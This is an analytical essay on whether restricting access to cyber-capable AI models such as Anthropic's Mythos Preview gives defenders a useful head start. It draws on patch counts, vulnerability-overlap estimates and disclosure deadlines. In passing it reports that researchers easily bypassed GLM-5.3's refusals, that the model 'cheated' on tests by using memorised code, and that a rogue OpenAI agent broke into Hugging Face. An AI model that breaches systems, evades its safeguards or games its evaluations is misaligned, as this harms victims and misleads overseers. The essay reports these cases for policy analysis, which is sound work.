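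### How much harm open access would do

When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it warned that the spread of such capabilities could severely harm economies, public safety and national security. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

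Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects AI, thinks such warnings went too far. In early autumn he argued that if Anthropic had accidentally let everyone download Mythos in April, the world would have been more or less fine. He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change. His evidence was GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. Lambert judged that GLM-5.3 had reached the dangerous level, but he saw little public evidence of change more than a month after its release.

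Lambert partly reconsidered his view at the end of October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). By then, reports of hacks had increased, and a run of critical disclosures, including flaws in PHP and GitLab, had become known as "Black October". He still largely stood by his view, but said he was nervous about it and was not a security expert. He conceded that "fine" understated the turbulence for anyone who had not expected any. So far, he said, he had seen technology companies having to work much harder, but had not seen public infrastructure go down.

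GLM-5.3 is an imperfect guide to what would have happened in April, because Glasswing's first partners had been searching and patching for more than four months by the time it came out. A quiet September might mean that the capability was less dangerous than people feared, or that defenders had already fixed some of the flaws attackers would have used. The second explanation works only if defenders had fixed a good share of those flaws, so the strength of Lambert's objection to the first premise depends partly on whether the third is true.

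The figures on actual attacks suggest a real but limited increase. Google's threat analysts counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The August count covers only one month and does not show how many of the attackers used AI. GLM-5.3 came out in August at the earliest, so it cannot have caused much of the rise.

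Attackers also use only a tiny fraction of known vulnerabilities. Hackaday (2026), citing the journalist Brian Krebs, reports that about 95,000 vulnerabilities received CVE numbers this year, and that only around 200 of them are on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. A sceptic can conclude that attackers already have more flaws than they need, so another ten thousand would make little difference. A defender of restriction can answer that attackers leave most flaws alone because writing exploits has been slow, skilled work, and that Mythos Preview does this work much better than earlier models. The list also omits flaws that attackers exploited without anyone noticing.

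The defender's answer is plausible, but attackers seem to have used AI mainly for the simpler task of exploiting known flaws that nobody has fixed. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers mostly still go after such flaws, only much faster and at larger scale. So the first premise holds in a moderate form. Open access to Mythos Preview in April would probably have been expensive and disruptive, but there is no evidence so far that it would have brought down essential services.

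### How long attackers take to catch up

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic estimated that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027) and could release them without safeguards against misuse.

In July, AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on cyber tasks. For each open-weight model, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* identifies the closed model with similar results and counts the months between the two releases. It estimates an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matches Claude Opus 4.6 from February on 70 short cyber tasks, but on the simulated corporate network "The Last Ones" it gets only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. DeepSeek's V4-Pro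 matches Opus 4.5, released five months before it, on the short tasks.

AISI describes this lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and says its setup probably understates the open models' abilities slightly. The closed models in the comparison were released by February, before the large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. The larger uncertainty was whether open models would repeat that jump as quickly, which AISI did not claim to know.

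In June, Anthropic estimated that many companies would have models comparable to Mythos Preview in 6 to 12 months. Less than four months later, on 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that such models "have now arrived", and named GLM-5.3. The estimate may still prove right, since GLM-5.3 came from one company. But attackers need only one such model if they can download it.

How closely GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview depends on the test. They were closest on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Anthropic's tests (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Chance alone could explain that difference. Researchers working with GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, and the model combined them into an attack that could read any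 file on a visitor's computer.

Other results put GLM-5.3 further behind. In Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, it scores 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, though it narrowly beats Mythos 5 at reproducing known flaws on CyberGym (84.5% to 83.8%). Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The same article cites a US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimate that GLM-5.3 trails the leading US systems by about four months.

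Irregular also found a reason to distrust some tests of discovery. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model relied partly on code it had reconstructed from memory, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model can find a planted flaw by comparing the altered code with a memorized original, but no clean original exists for a flaw that has been in the code all along, which is the kind an attacker would look for. Irregular has seen closed models use memorized code in the same way, so the finding is a reason to lower estimates of discovery skill in general more than to lengthen the estimated lag.

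Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has defended restriction since April, so it has an interest in finding GLM-5.3 dangerous. But the American government's testers also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work, and Irregular, which is independent of both companies, reached a similar conclusion. Anthropic's finding about safeguards is also hard to dismiss, because Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's refusals in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts, and the model refused none of Irregular's tasks.

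The lag varies a good deal between models. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did better than GLM-5.2 but fell far short of the leading US models on exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, cautions that its estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber capability is less certain than its other estimates because it rests on ExploitBench alone. GLM-5.3 came out soon afterwards and was much closer to the leading models, so an estimate of the lag based on the best open model can be out of date within a month.

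### Catching up on some tasks before others

Attackers do not have to match Mythos Preview at everything. Its lead in finding vulnerabilities was the first to shrink, and Epoch AI had doubted from the start that this lead was large. Attackers may also get more out of a weaker model by giving it better tools. The Chinese security company 360 said in June that its Tulongfeng system matched Mythos by combining AI models with security data and automated tools, although Baptista and Chen note that nobody has independently verified this.

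Smaller models can already exploit flaws that are public. Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the Z.ai model, public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw, and the model combined the two into a working exploit. According to Kumari, this took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of work by the model, and cost $20.40. The result does not show that a small model could have found the two flaws by itself.

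Real attackers have done similar things. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described an attacker with a zero-day exploit that Google believed AI had helped develop, the first such case it had seen. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that. In November, Google reported finding a system called exploit_agent on a server its operator had left exposed to the internet. The system linked several AI agents and used both leading commercial models and models running on the operator's own computers. It compared popular web applications before and after their makers announced patches, worked out what each patch had fixed, then wrote and ran an exploit, all without human involvement. The server also held data stolen from victims.

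Nothing in the accounts of Google's report suggests that exploit_agent needed a model as strong as Mythos Preview. So by the autumn, the second premise was at best partly true for attacks on flaws that already had a patch. It is still plausible for unknown flaws in well-protected software, where GPT-6 Astra seems clearly ahead of any model that attackers can download.

No single company can set the length of the head start either. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level to Mythos Preview in the same month. AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models. Even if Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview to itself, the length of the head start would have depended on what OpenAI and the Chinese developers released.

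The head start is also shorter for defenders who join late. Glasswing's launch partners had Mythos Preview for more than four months before GLM-5.3 came out. The roughly 150 organisations that joined on 2 June had less than three months, even if they got access that day. Defenders outside every programme got a head start only through the fixes that others produced for software they use.

### Do two searchers find the same flaws?

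Repairs made during the head start protect people only if they remove flaws that attackers would have found. Suppose a program contains a thousand serious flaws. Defenders repair a hundred of them, and attackers would later have found a hundred of the same thousand. The repairs remove everything the attackers would have found if the two sets are identical, and none of it if the sets don't overlap.

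Before AI systems could do this work, researchers estimated the overlap from rediscovery, when a second party independently finds a flaw that someone else already knows about. In 2017 the research institute RAND studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private stockpile and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined records of several thousand flaws, mostly in browsers and the Android operating system, and estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are rediscovered within a year.

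The two studies looked at different kinds of flaw. Someone who builds a secret stockpile has reason to keep flaws that others are unlikely to find, whereas many people search browsers for flaws and report them. Even the higher estimate weakens the third premise. If defenders find only a fifth of the flaws that attackers find, fixing every flaw they discover would still leave attackers with the other four-fifths.

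AI has probably increased the overlap between the bugs that different researchers find. The maintainers of OpenSSH, a program that administrators worldwide use to log in to remote machines, now issue releases more often instead of saving up fixes. According to Hackaday, they explain that they have seen "a number of cases" in which AI tools identified a security bug and a different researcher then discovered it independently. This is to be expected, because copies of one model tend to find the same bugs. Models from different companies may also find similar bugs, since they were trained on much of the same open-source code.

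However, the maintainers did not give a total, so nobody can convert "a number of cases" into a rate and compare it with the 2017 estimates. They were also describing a single program that many skilled people examine. Overlap is probably lower in obscure industrial software, which has many flaws and few people looking for them.

Early repairs are more valuable when defenders and attackers tend to find the same flaws. But a flaw that a defender has reported and a maintainer has not yet fixed is also more dangerous, because an attacker is more likely to find it too. This makes long periods of private disclosure harder to justify. In November Anthropic cut its own deadline for high- and critical-severity flaws from 90 days to 30, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review*.

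### What a patch gives away

A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so it can increase the danger to machines that have not installed it. Security specialists call a flaw that has a patch but remains open on some machines an n-day. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that attackers find AI especially useful for n-days because the model mainly has to read the old code, the new code and the maker's notes on what changed, while the hunt for a zero-day covers a whole program.

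Defenders can have very little time before attackers exploit a flaw. In August attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut, a program that organisations use to manage printing. One let them bypass the login, and the two together could let them run their own code on the server. Research that Google cites indicates that the attackers used a language model to develop and test the exploit and to choose targets, and that they launched a mass attack four days after the flaws became public, according to Mynavi News' *Google、AIが人の手を借りずにサイバー攻撃を実行する事例を初確認* (2026).

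A serious objection to restricted access is that it produces many patches, and each patch reveals a flaw that attackers might never have found. An organisation that takes two months to install updates could be less safe than if nobody had searched the code.

The objection is strongest for flaws that attackers would otherwise have missed, so it weakens as attackers and defenders find more of the same flaws. Automatic updates weaken it too, since most users of a browser get a patch without doing anything. Attackers' tools also have limits for now. Help Net Security reports that after PHP's maintainers patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online that did not work. Google says the automated attack systems now in use leave traces that make them easier to catch, but it expects attackers to become stealthier.

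Leaving flaws unrepaired is also unsafe, because attackers can find them without a patch to reveal them. A suspected Chinese espionage group exploited an unknown flaw in VMware's vCenter, which companies use to manage their servers, for more than two months before a patch existed. The objection does show that progress has to be measured by installed patches. A programme that counts the flaws it has found, or even the patches that maintainers have published, may be counting new dangers as well as repairs.

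### A calculation of the head start

A simple model shows how these factors combine. Suppose each month defenders find a fraction *r* of the remaining flaws, fix them and install the repairs, and the head start lasts *L* months. By the end, defenders have removed a share 1 − exp(−*rL*) of the original flaws.

With *r* = 0.10 and *L* = 6, defenders remove 45% of the flaws, but lowering *r* to 0.02 reduces this to 11%. The resulting reduction in what attackers can find is this percentage multiplied by the overlap, the share of attackers' finds that defenders would also find. All these numbers are illustrative assumptions and don't show how quickly flaws are actually repaired.

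| Repaired each month (*r*) | Head start (*L*) | Share of flaws removed | Cut in attackers' finds, 20% overlap | Cut in attackers' finds, 80% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 months | 26% | 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 6 months | 45% | 9% | 36% |
| 10% | 12 months | 70% | 14% | 56% |
| 2% | 3 months | 6% | 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 6 months | 11% | 2% | 9% |
| 2% | 12 months | 21% | 4% | 17% |

The 20% column is based on the upper end of the estimate by Herr and his co-authors. That figure is only a rough substitute, because it measures how often two parties found the same flaw within a year, while the model's input is the share of flaws found by attackers that defenders could ever have found. The 80% column is a guess at what that share might be if both sides use similar AI systems.

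The formula depends only on the product of the repair rate, *r*, and the length of the head start, *L*, so doubling either has the same effect. Developers have little control over *L*, which seems to be shrinking, but they and their partners have more control over *r*. At 2% a month, defenders would need 30 months to remove the 45% that they could remove in six months at 10%, and no estimate of the lag is close to that long.

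The slowest step determines *r*. Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. If that is right, giving more organisations a model that finds flaws will hardly raise *r* unless they also use it to repair them. Paying people to review reports or helping customers install updates might do more. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets some customers install patches written by AI agents before its engineers have finished reviewing them. This raises *r*, but customers risk installing a bad patch. For devices whose makers no longer issue patches, *r* is close to zero however long the head start lasts, unless the owners replace them.

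The model treats all flaws as equally serious, so it underestimates defenders who repair the worst ones first. It assumes a constant *r*, although the easy repairs probably come early. It also leaves out the new flaws that programmers add each month and the harm that a published patch can do to those who have not installed it.

### When restriction stops being worth its cost

Restriction also denies attackers the capability for as long as it works, a benefit that does not depend on defenders. If an unguarded release would have caused the same amount of harm every month, a six-month restriction avoids six months of harm, even if nobody repairs any flaws. With an overlap of 50%, repairs cut later harm by about 6% at *r* = 0.02, which over the following year avoids the equivalent of another 0.7 months of harm. At *r* = 0.10, they cut it by about 23%, equivalent to 2.7 months.

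On these assumptions, most of the benefit over the first year and a half comes from the delay, even if defenders work quickly. Developers, however, emphasise what defenders achieve when they present their programmes. The six months are also an upper limit, because a developer could instead release the model to everyone with its cyber capabilities blocked, as Anthropic did with Fable, which would also keep the capability from many attackers.

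Restriction harms the defenders who are left out and everyone who relies on their software. Suppose approved users repair 2% of the remaining flaws each month, and general access would raise this to 3%. Over six months, restricted access would remove about 11% of the flaws and general access about 17%. While attackers lack a comparable model, delaying their access may justify leaving the additional flaws unrepaired. Once attackers have one, restriction no longer delays them but still slows repairs.

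Restrictions on a given level of capability should therefore end when attackers can get that capability elsewhere without effective safeguards. It may be right to end them sooner if they are expected to delay attackers only briefly and many capable defenders are waiting for access. If repairs are slow, longer restrictions can still postpone harm, but the software is unlikely to be much safer when they end.

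The condition applies to a level of capability, not to a whole programme. By Anthropic's account, it was met for Mythos Preview by 29 September at the latest, at least for building exploits. A week later the company opened applications for its Mythos models to individual defenders, which fits the argument whether or not GLM-5.3 prompted the decision. The condition did not yet seem to be met for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would put a comparable open-weight model between January and April 2027. This estimate extrapolates from older models, and the last such forecast, made by Anthropic in June, overestimated the lag.

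Supporters of restriction can fairly reply that an open-weight model also helps the excluded defenders. Baptista and Chen report that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, said it had used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when a rogue OpenAI agent broke into its systems. If anyone can download a comparable model, withholding the restricted one harms defenders less than the calculation suggests. It still does some harm, because a small hospital or a volunteer maintainer may be unable to run a large model, or unwilling to trust one that broke explicit instructions in Irregular's tests.

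In June, Anthropic set robust safeguards as its condition for general access. That condition makes sense while Anthropic's own model is the easiest way to get the capability. It becomes much less useful once an attacker can download a similar model and remove its refusals, since even perfect safeguards on Claude would not affect that attacker. A developer deciding when to widen access therefore has to keep testing its competitors' open models as well as its own safeguards.

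## What the programmes have found and what has been fixed

Developers, critics and journalists have published counts of five different things, and people often cite a figure for one in an argument about another. This makes it harder to judge how well defenders have used their head start by counting repairs.

- A candidate finding is anything a model reports as a possible flaw, before a person has checked it.
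- A verified finding is one that a person has reproduced and judged to be real.
- A reported finding is one that the finder has sent to the maintainer.
- A fixed flaw is one for which the maintainer has released a patch.
- An installed fix is a patch running on a machine that used to have the flaw.

The findings counted at one step were not always counted at the step before. For instance, Anthropic sends some findings to maintainers without checking them, so its reported findings include some that nobody has verified.

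### Anthropic's search of open-source code

Anthropic (2026) tracks its search of open-source software on a public dashboard. On 2 November it showed 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic had sent maintainers 5,087 findings across 680 projects and knew of patches for 629.

Patches existed for 1.7% of the candidates, but people had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates, and maintainers cannot fix flaws that are still waiting in Anthropic's queue. The share of reported findings with a patch, 12.4%, is a better measure of how maintainers are coping. It is still uncertain, because 3,225 of the reports went out without an outside check and may include false alarms.

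On 22 May the same dashboard showed 1,596 reports and 97 patches, according to a message to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). The patched share has doubled since then, but the number of reports without a patch has roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers released about 100 patches a month over that period, while Anthropic's models added about 2,800 candidates a month. A hundred patches a month is about 2% of the reports still open in November, which is close to the slower repair rate in the head-start calculation. That calculation covers installed fixes for all flaws, whereas the 2% counts released patches for reported flaws, so the comparable rate for this software is probably below 2%.

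The dashboard covers only open-source code, although Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also applies to closed-source software that the company has permission to examine. SecurityWeek notes that Anthropic did much of the open-source scanning itself. The dashboard therefore shows the results of only one part of Project Glasswing. If a partner such as Apple or Cisco used Mythos Preview to repair one of its own products, the repair would not appear in these totals.

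### 629 fixes or 217

Alongside the dashboard, Anthropic keeps a ledger that lists each finding it has reported or plans to report. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity counted 7,349 entries in the November ledger, 217 of them marked as fixed. He called the numbers "damning". By his count, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates and 15 fixes since early September.

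Of the 7,349 entries, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419, which leaves 5,276. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, describes these as real, unique vulnerabilities. "Unique" is fair as far as anyone knows, but "real" goes too far, since the ledger includes the reports that nobody outside Anthropic checked. The 217 fixes are 4.1% of the 5,276 entries and 0.57% of all candidates. (Poireault's article puts the second share below 0.5%.)

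The ledger and the dashboard evidently describe the same work, since they give almost the same number of findings reported by Anthropic, 5,083 and 5,087. Yet the dashboard lists nearly three times as many fixes. Garrity (2026) noticed a similar gap in September, when the dashboard listed 421 fixes and the ledger 202, and suspected in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that AI had helped to compile the ledger without enough human review. A more innocent possible explanation is that Anthropic, which keeps the affected project's name secret until the disclosure period ends, may also wait until then to mark the entry as fixed. Its published definitions do not make clear which explanation is correct.

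Either way, maintainers are unlikely to have fixed only 15 flaws in two months, because the dashboard's total rose by 208 in that time. The higher figure of 629 is probably more accurate. It may be too low, since some maintainers release a fix without announcing it and Anthropic then has to look for the patch. But both figures come from Anthropic, and outsiders can check only the findings whose details it has revealed.

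The number of duplicates rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of the company's own findings, so the rise shows that Anthropic had counted many bugs twice and in many cases had reported them twice. Duplicate reports are a failing because a maintainer has to work out that they describe one bug. But Garrity also reads too much into the rise when he takes it as a sign that other people had found the flaws while Anthropic was withholding them.

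There is some better evidence for his worry. In the ledger, Garrity found 18 flaws that already had a patch when Anthropic reported them. In June, VulnCheck had pointed to a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the security company AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic's report arrived. Delay in reporting does waste effort, although 18 cases do not show how often this happens.

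VulnCheck has also counted the flaws in the public CVE catalogue that it can trace to Anthropic. It found 442, about 0.5% of this year's total, and knows of attacks using only two of them. One was a critical flaw in the publishing software Ghost that let a stranger read the database. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and exploits, so it has a commercial reason to argue that customers should worry more about exploited flaws than newly discovered ones. Its list is public, so others can check the count.

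The number of exploited flaws does not show whether the findings were dangerous. Attackers leave most known flaws alone, whoever found them. The programme would also have succeeded if everyone repaired a flaw before attackers learned of it, but that flaw would never be counted as exploited. The 0.5% share is a weak measure too, because many repairs never get a CVE. Anthropic's dashboard shows 230 CVEs but 503 advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub, and a company that repairs its own online service may publish neither.

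### What the partners found in their own software

Anthropic announced on 22 May that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, and repeated the figure on 2 June. Most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity, and its team considered the false-alarm rate lower than that of human testers.

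These figures count flaws found. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 had been verified or fixed, or whether the partners or the model rated their severity. Who did the rating could change the total considerably. Among the entries in the September ledger that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The outside firms gave the same rating as Claude in 88% of cases. Anthropic explains that maintainers often apply project-specific rules that the model does not know. If partners rated their own software, they would know those rules, so the 10,000 may be less overstated than the ledger suggests.

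Anthropic promised at the launch that its public report would cover the vulnerabilities fixed, as far as it could disclose them. The May update arrived in time and gave some examples, but no total for the partners' fixes. Anthropic has good reason to withhold the details of unrepaired flaws, but a total would not identify any of them. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained about this kind of secrecy in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He wrote that almost none of the flaws had a patch, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it.

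Firefox is the best-documented case among the partners. Mozilla reported finding and fixing 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Firefox updates itself on most users' computers, so most of the fixes have probably reached users. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's researchers had searched Firefox with Opus 4.6. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity.

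Mozilla could repair so many flaws because it employs the people who maintain the code. Customers of Claude Security were also fixing their own code. In the product's first three weeks, they used Opus 4.7, a model Anthropic sells to everyone, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is more than three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched from Anthropic's reports by November. Anthropic did not say how serious the customers' vulnerabilities were, but the difference suggests that the speed of repair depends more on who controls the code than on which model found the flaw.

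### The work left to maintainers

A maintainer who receives a report has to reproduce the problem and decide whether it matters. Some real bugs are not vulnerabilities. For example, a bug that lets a program's users act as administrators gives nobody new powers if only administrators can run the program. CNCF's *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), written for open-source maintainers, estimates that each report can take hours to days to evaluate. At four hours each, evaluating Anthropic's 5,087 reports would take one person about eleven years of full-time work, not including time spent writing patches.

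By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some had asked it to report more slowly. The company gave three reasons for the small number of patches at that point: many reports were still recent, it had not noticed some patches, and its findings were adding to the work of already overloaded maintainers. The first reason is much weaker now, but the third matches what maintainers describe.

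curl, the heavily audited library in which Mythos Preview first found only one minor vulnerability, shows what this load is like. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, has said that the rate of security reports doubled in a year, according to the Atlantic Council. One week in September he cleared the project's whole inbox and wrote advisories for thirteen confirmed flaws. Then the next wave arrived, as he recounts in *[Daniel's week] September 13, 2026*. On 20 October the project began to handle reports of low and medium severity in public instead of privately, and more than 50 came in over the next three and a half weeks.

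AI has also brought curl some help. More than 200 people have contributed code this year, a record for the project, and many of them clearly use AI tools. Stenberg adds in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026* that the public reports give newcomers something to work on. But he now spends more of his time reviewing their contributions.

### The OSS Scanner

Anthropic did not respond when *Infosecurity Magazine* asked about VulnCheck's analysis, but it had already given its explanation in October. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings. At the time, it had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. In response, it launched the OSS Scanner on 8 October, a free service that regularly scans a project and sends the results to its maintainers without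 human review.

Projects have to sign up, and Anthropic accepts established ones that matter to many users' security. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Overwhelmed maintainers can stay with the slower, reviewed reports. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that the service has no mandatory 90-day deadline. She also reports that in an early check of 97 findings, 85 met the criteria, 11 were duplicates and one was invalid.

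curl's results looked quite different. The project signed up at the end of October, partly because Anthropic had recently found a high-severity flaw in it. On 5 November an automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities and another 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, writes that Claude had rated one of the 45 as medium and the rest as low, and that many came with a suggested patch. By VulnCheck's count a few days later, the project had published 34 of the reports, rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity and left nine undecided. On 14 November, in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*, Stenberg put the number of confirmed vulnerabilities at five out of 45. Almost all the others were "just bugs".

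VulnCheck argues that this casts doubt on the 94.2% of reviewed findings that Anthropic's dashboard counts as real, but the two numbers measure different things. The outside firms check whether a bug exists, and the dashboard counts a finding as real even if it is a duplicate or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because the project doesn't consider it a security problem. Stenberg decided whether each bug was a vulnerability in curl. Anthropic also gives the firms the most serious findings first, whereas curl received low-severity findings that had not been reviewed. Most of the rejected reports seem to have described real errors in the code.

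Maintainers still need to know which bugs are vulnerabilities, because a vulnerability needs an advisory and a CVE, and often a quick release, while an ordinary bug can wait. A service that labels 45 bugs as vulnerabilities when about five qualify leaves the maintainer to sort them out. VulnCheck is right that the OSS Scanner moves the checking from Anthropic to volunteers, though only to volunteers who asked for it. Stenberg did not complain about that. He expected that other people with AI tools would otherwise have found the same problems and reported them one by one.

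Sending maintainers a tested patch with each report might save them more time. The newsletter tl;dr sec reports that Google has connected its repair tool CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, the long-running service that inspired Anthropic's scanner. CodeMender takes a crash that OSS-Fuzz found, looks for the cause, writes a patch and tests it in isolation. The maintainer still has to judge the patch. This approach works best for flaws that cause a crash.

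### Results from OpenAI, European agencies and Microsoft

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November, it said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to UA.News, which relies on Channel NewsAsia. Mozilla rated them high-severity and had begun to issue fixes. The model also helped to write working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, of which 588 were new. OpenAI sent the kernel's developers details of 304 critical findings with proposed fixes, so at least 284 of the new flaws were not included. UA.News does not say how many of the flaws in either product now have a patch.

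OpenAI's researchers found another 81 flaws in Mozilla's code only months after Mozilla had fixed 271 found with Mythos Preview. Some of the 81 may be in code that Mozilla has added since. But if many are older, a thorough search with a leading model still leaves many flaws that a later search can find, and defenders would benefit less from a head start as attackers' models improve.

European agencies have reported smaller numbers with clearer outcomes. In November ENISA and CERT-EU, which protects the networks of EU institutions, published a review that used several frontier models, some of them from OpenAI, to examine 27 software projects. According to OpenAI, which has an interest in the result, maintainers had assessed 88 of the possible issues and confirmed 95% of those as genuine. The percentage covers all the models together, so it doesn't measure Daybreak's results separately.

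ENISA separately used OpenAI's models to identify four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have published fixes. Poland's response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six in the operating system of MikroTik's routers. Researchers directed the search and tested each finding on real devices. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska's tests confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks it had observed.

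Microsoft has the largest count of fixes. Its November release fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities, 63 of them critical, compared with about 100 a month last year. Hackaday, citing the journalist Brian Krebs, puts this year's total above 5,100. Microsoft is a Glasswing partner, but the published figures do not show how many of these flaws Mythos found, and outside researchers using other tools also report flaws to Microsoft.

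| Search | Candidates | Verified | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's search of open-source code, 2 November | 37,966 | 6,009 | 5,087, of which 3,225 had no outside check | 629 on the dashboard, 217 in the ledger |
| Glasswing partners, by June | More than 10,000, high or critical only | Not published | Not published | No total published |
| Mozilla with Mythos Preview, Firefox 150 | Not published | 271 | Found by Mozilla itself | 271 |
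| OSS Scanner on curl, 14 November | 45 | 5 | 45 | Not published |
| GPT-6 Cyber on Firefox | Not published | 81 | 81 | Fixes begun, no count |
| GPT-6 Cyber on the Linux kernel | Not published | 948 with exploits, 588 of them new | 304 critical findings | No count |
| ENISA and CERT-EU review | Not published | About 84 of the 88 assessed | At least 88 | Not published |
| Microsoft, November release | Not published | Not published | Not published | Nearly 1,100 |

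There are no figures for how many fixes have been installed. Software makers are best placed to provide them, since many can see which versions their customers run.

### Shorter deadlines for disclosure

While maintainers struggle with the volume of reports, some finders are giving them less time. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, announced in November that it will publish each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. The limit will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Since 2021 it had given software makers up to 90 days to produce a fix and then waited another 30 for users to install it.

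Zorz (2026), in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, gives the team's reasons. Language models help attackers find secret flaws and exploit new patches quickly, so the team thinks another month of secrecy can give users a false sense of safety. The team also now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it no longer has time to negotiate over each one. It makes exceptions for flaws that attackers are already exploiting or that others have published, and it may give hardware makers more time.

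The policy harms users most when attackers would not have found the flaw themselves, because they then learn about it from the publication before a patch exists. Project Zero accepts this harm to put pressure on software makers. A large company can respond by assigning more engineers, but a volunteer usually has nobody to assign.

Maintainers' advocates are therefore right to worry about Anthropic cutting its deadline for serious flaws from 90 days to 30, if the cut applies in full to small projects. In May the company reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, which would fit within 30 days. But such an average can include only flaws already patched, so it leaves out the ones that take longest. VulnCheck noted in June that Anthropic reserves the right to adjust its deadlines, and small projects may depend on how generously it extends them.

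### What would show the effect of restricted access

Restricted access does not account for all the repairs in the table, or for all the flaws that remain open. Models that anyone can buy also improved in 2026, and companies spent more money and staff time on searching their code. Anthropic could have scanned open-source projects and reported the results without admitting any partners. OpenAI's own researchers produced the GPT-6 Cyber figures. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, Mozilla could presumably have used it to fix the same 271 flaws.

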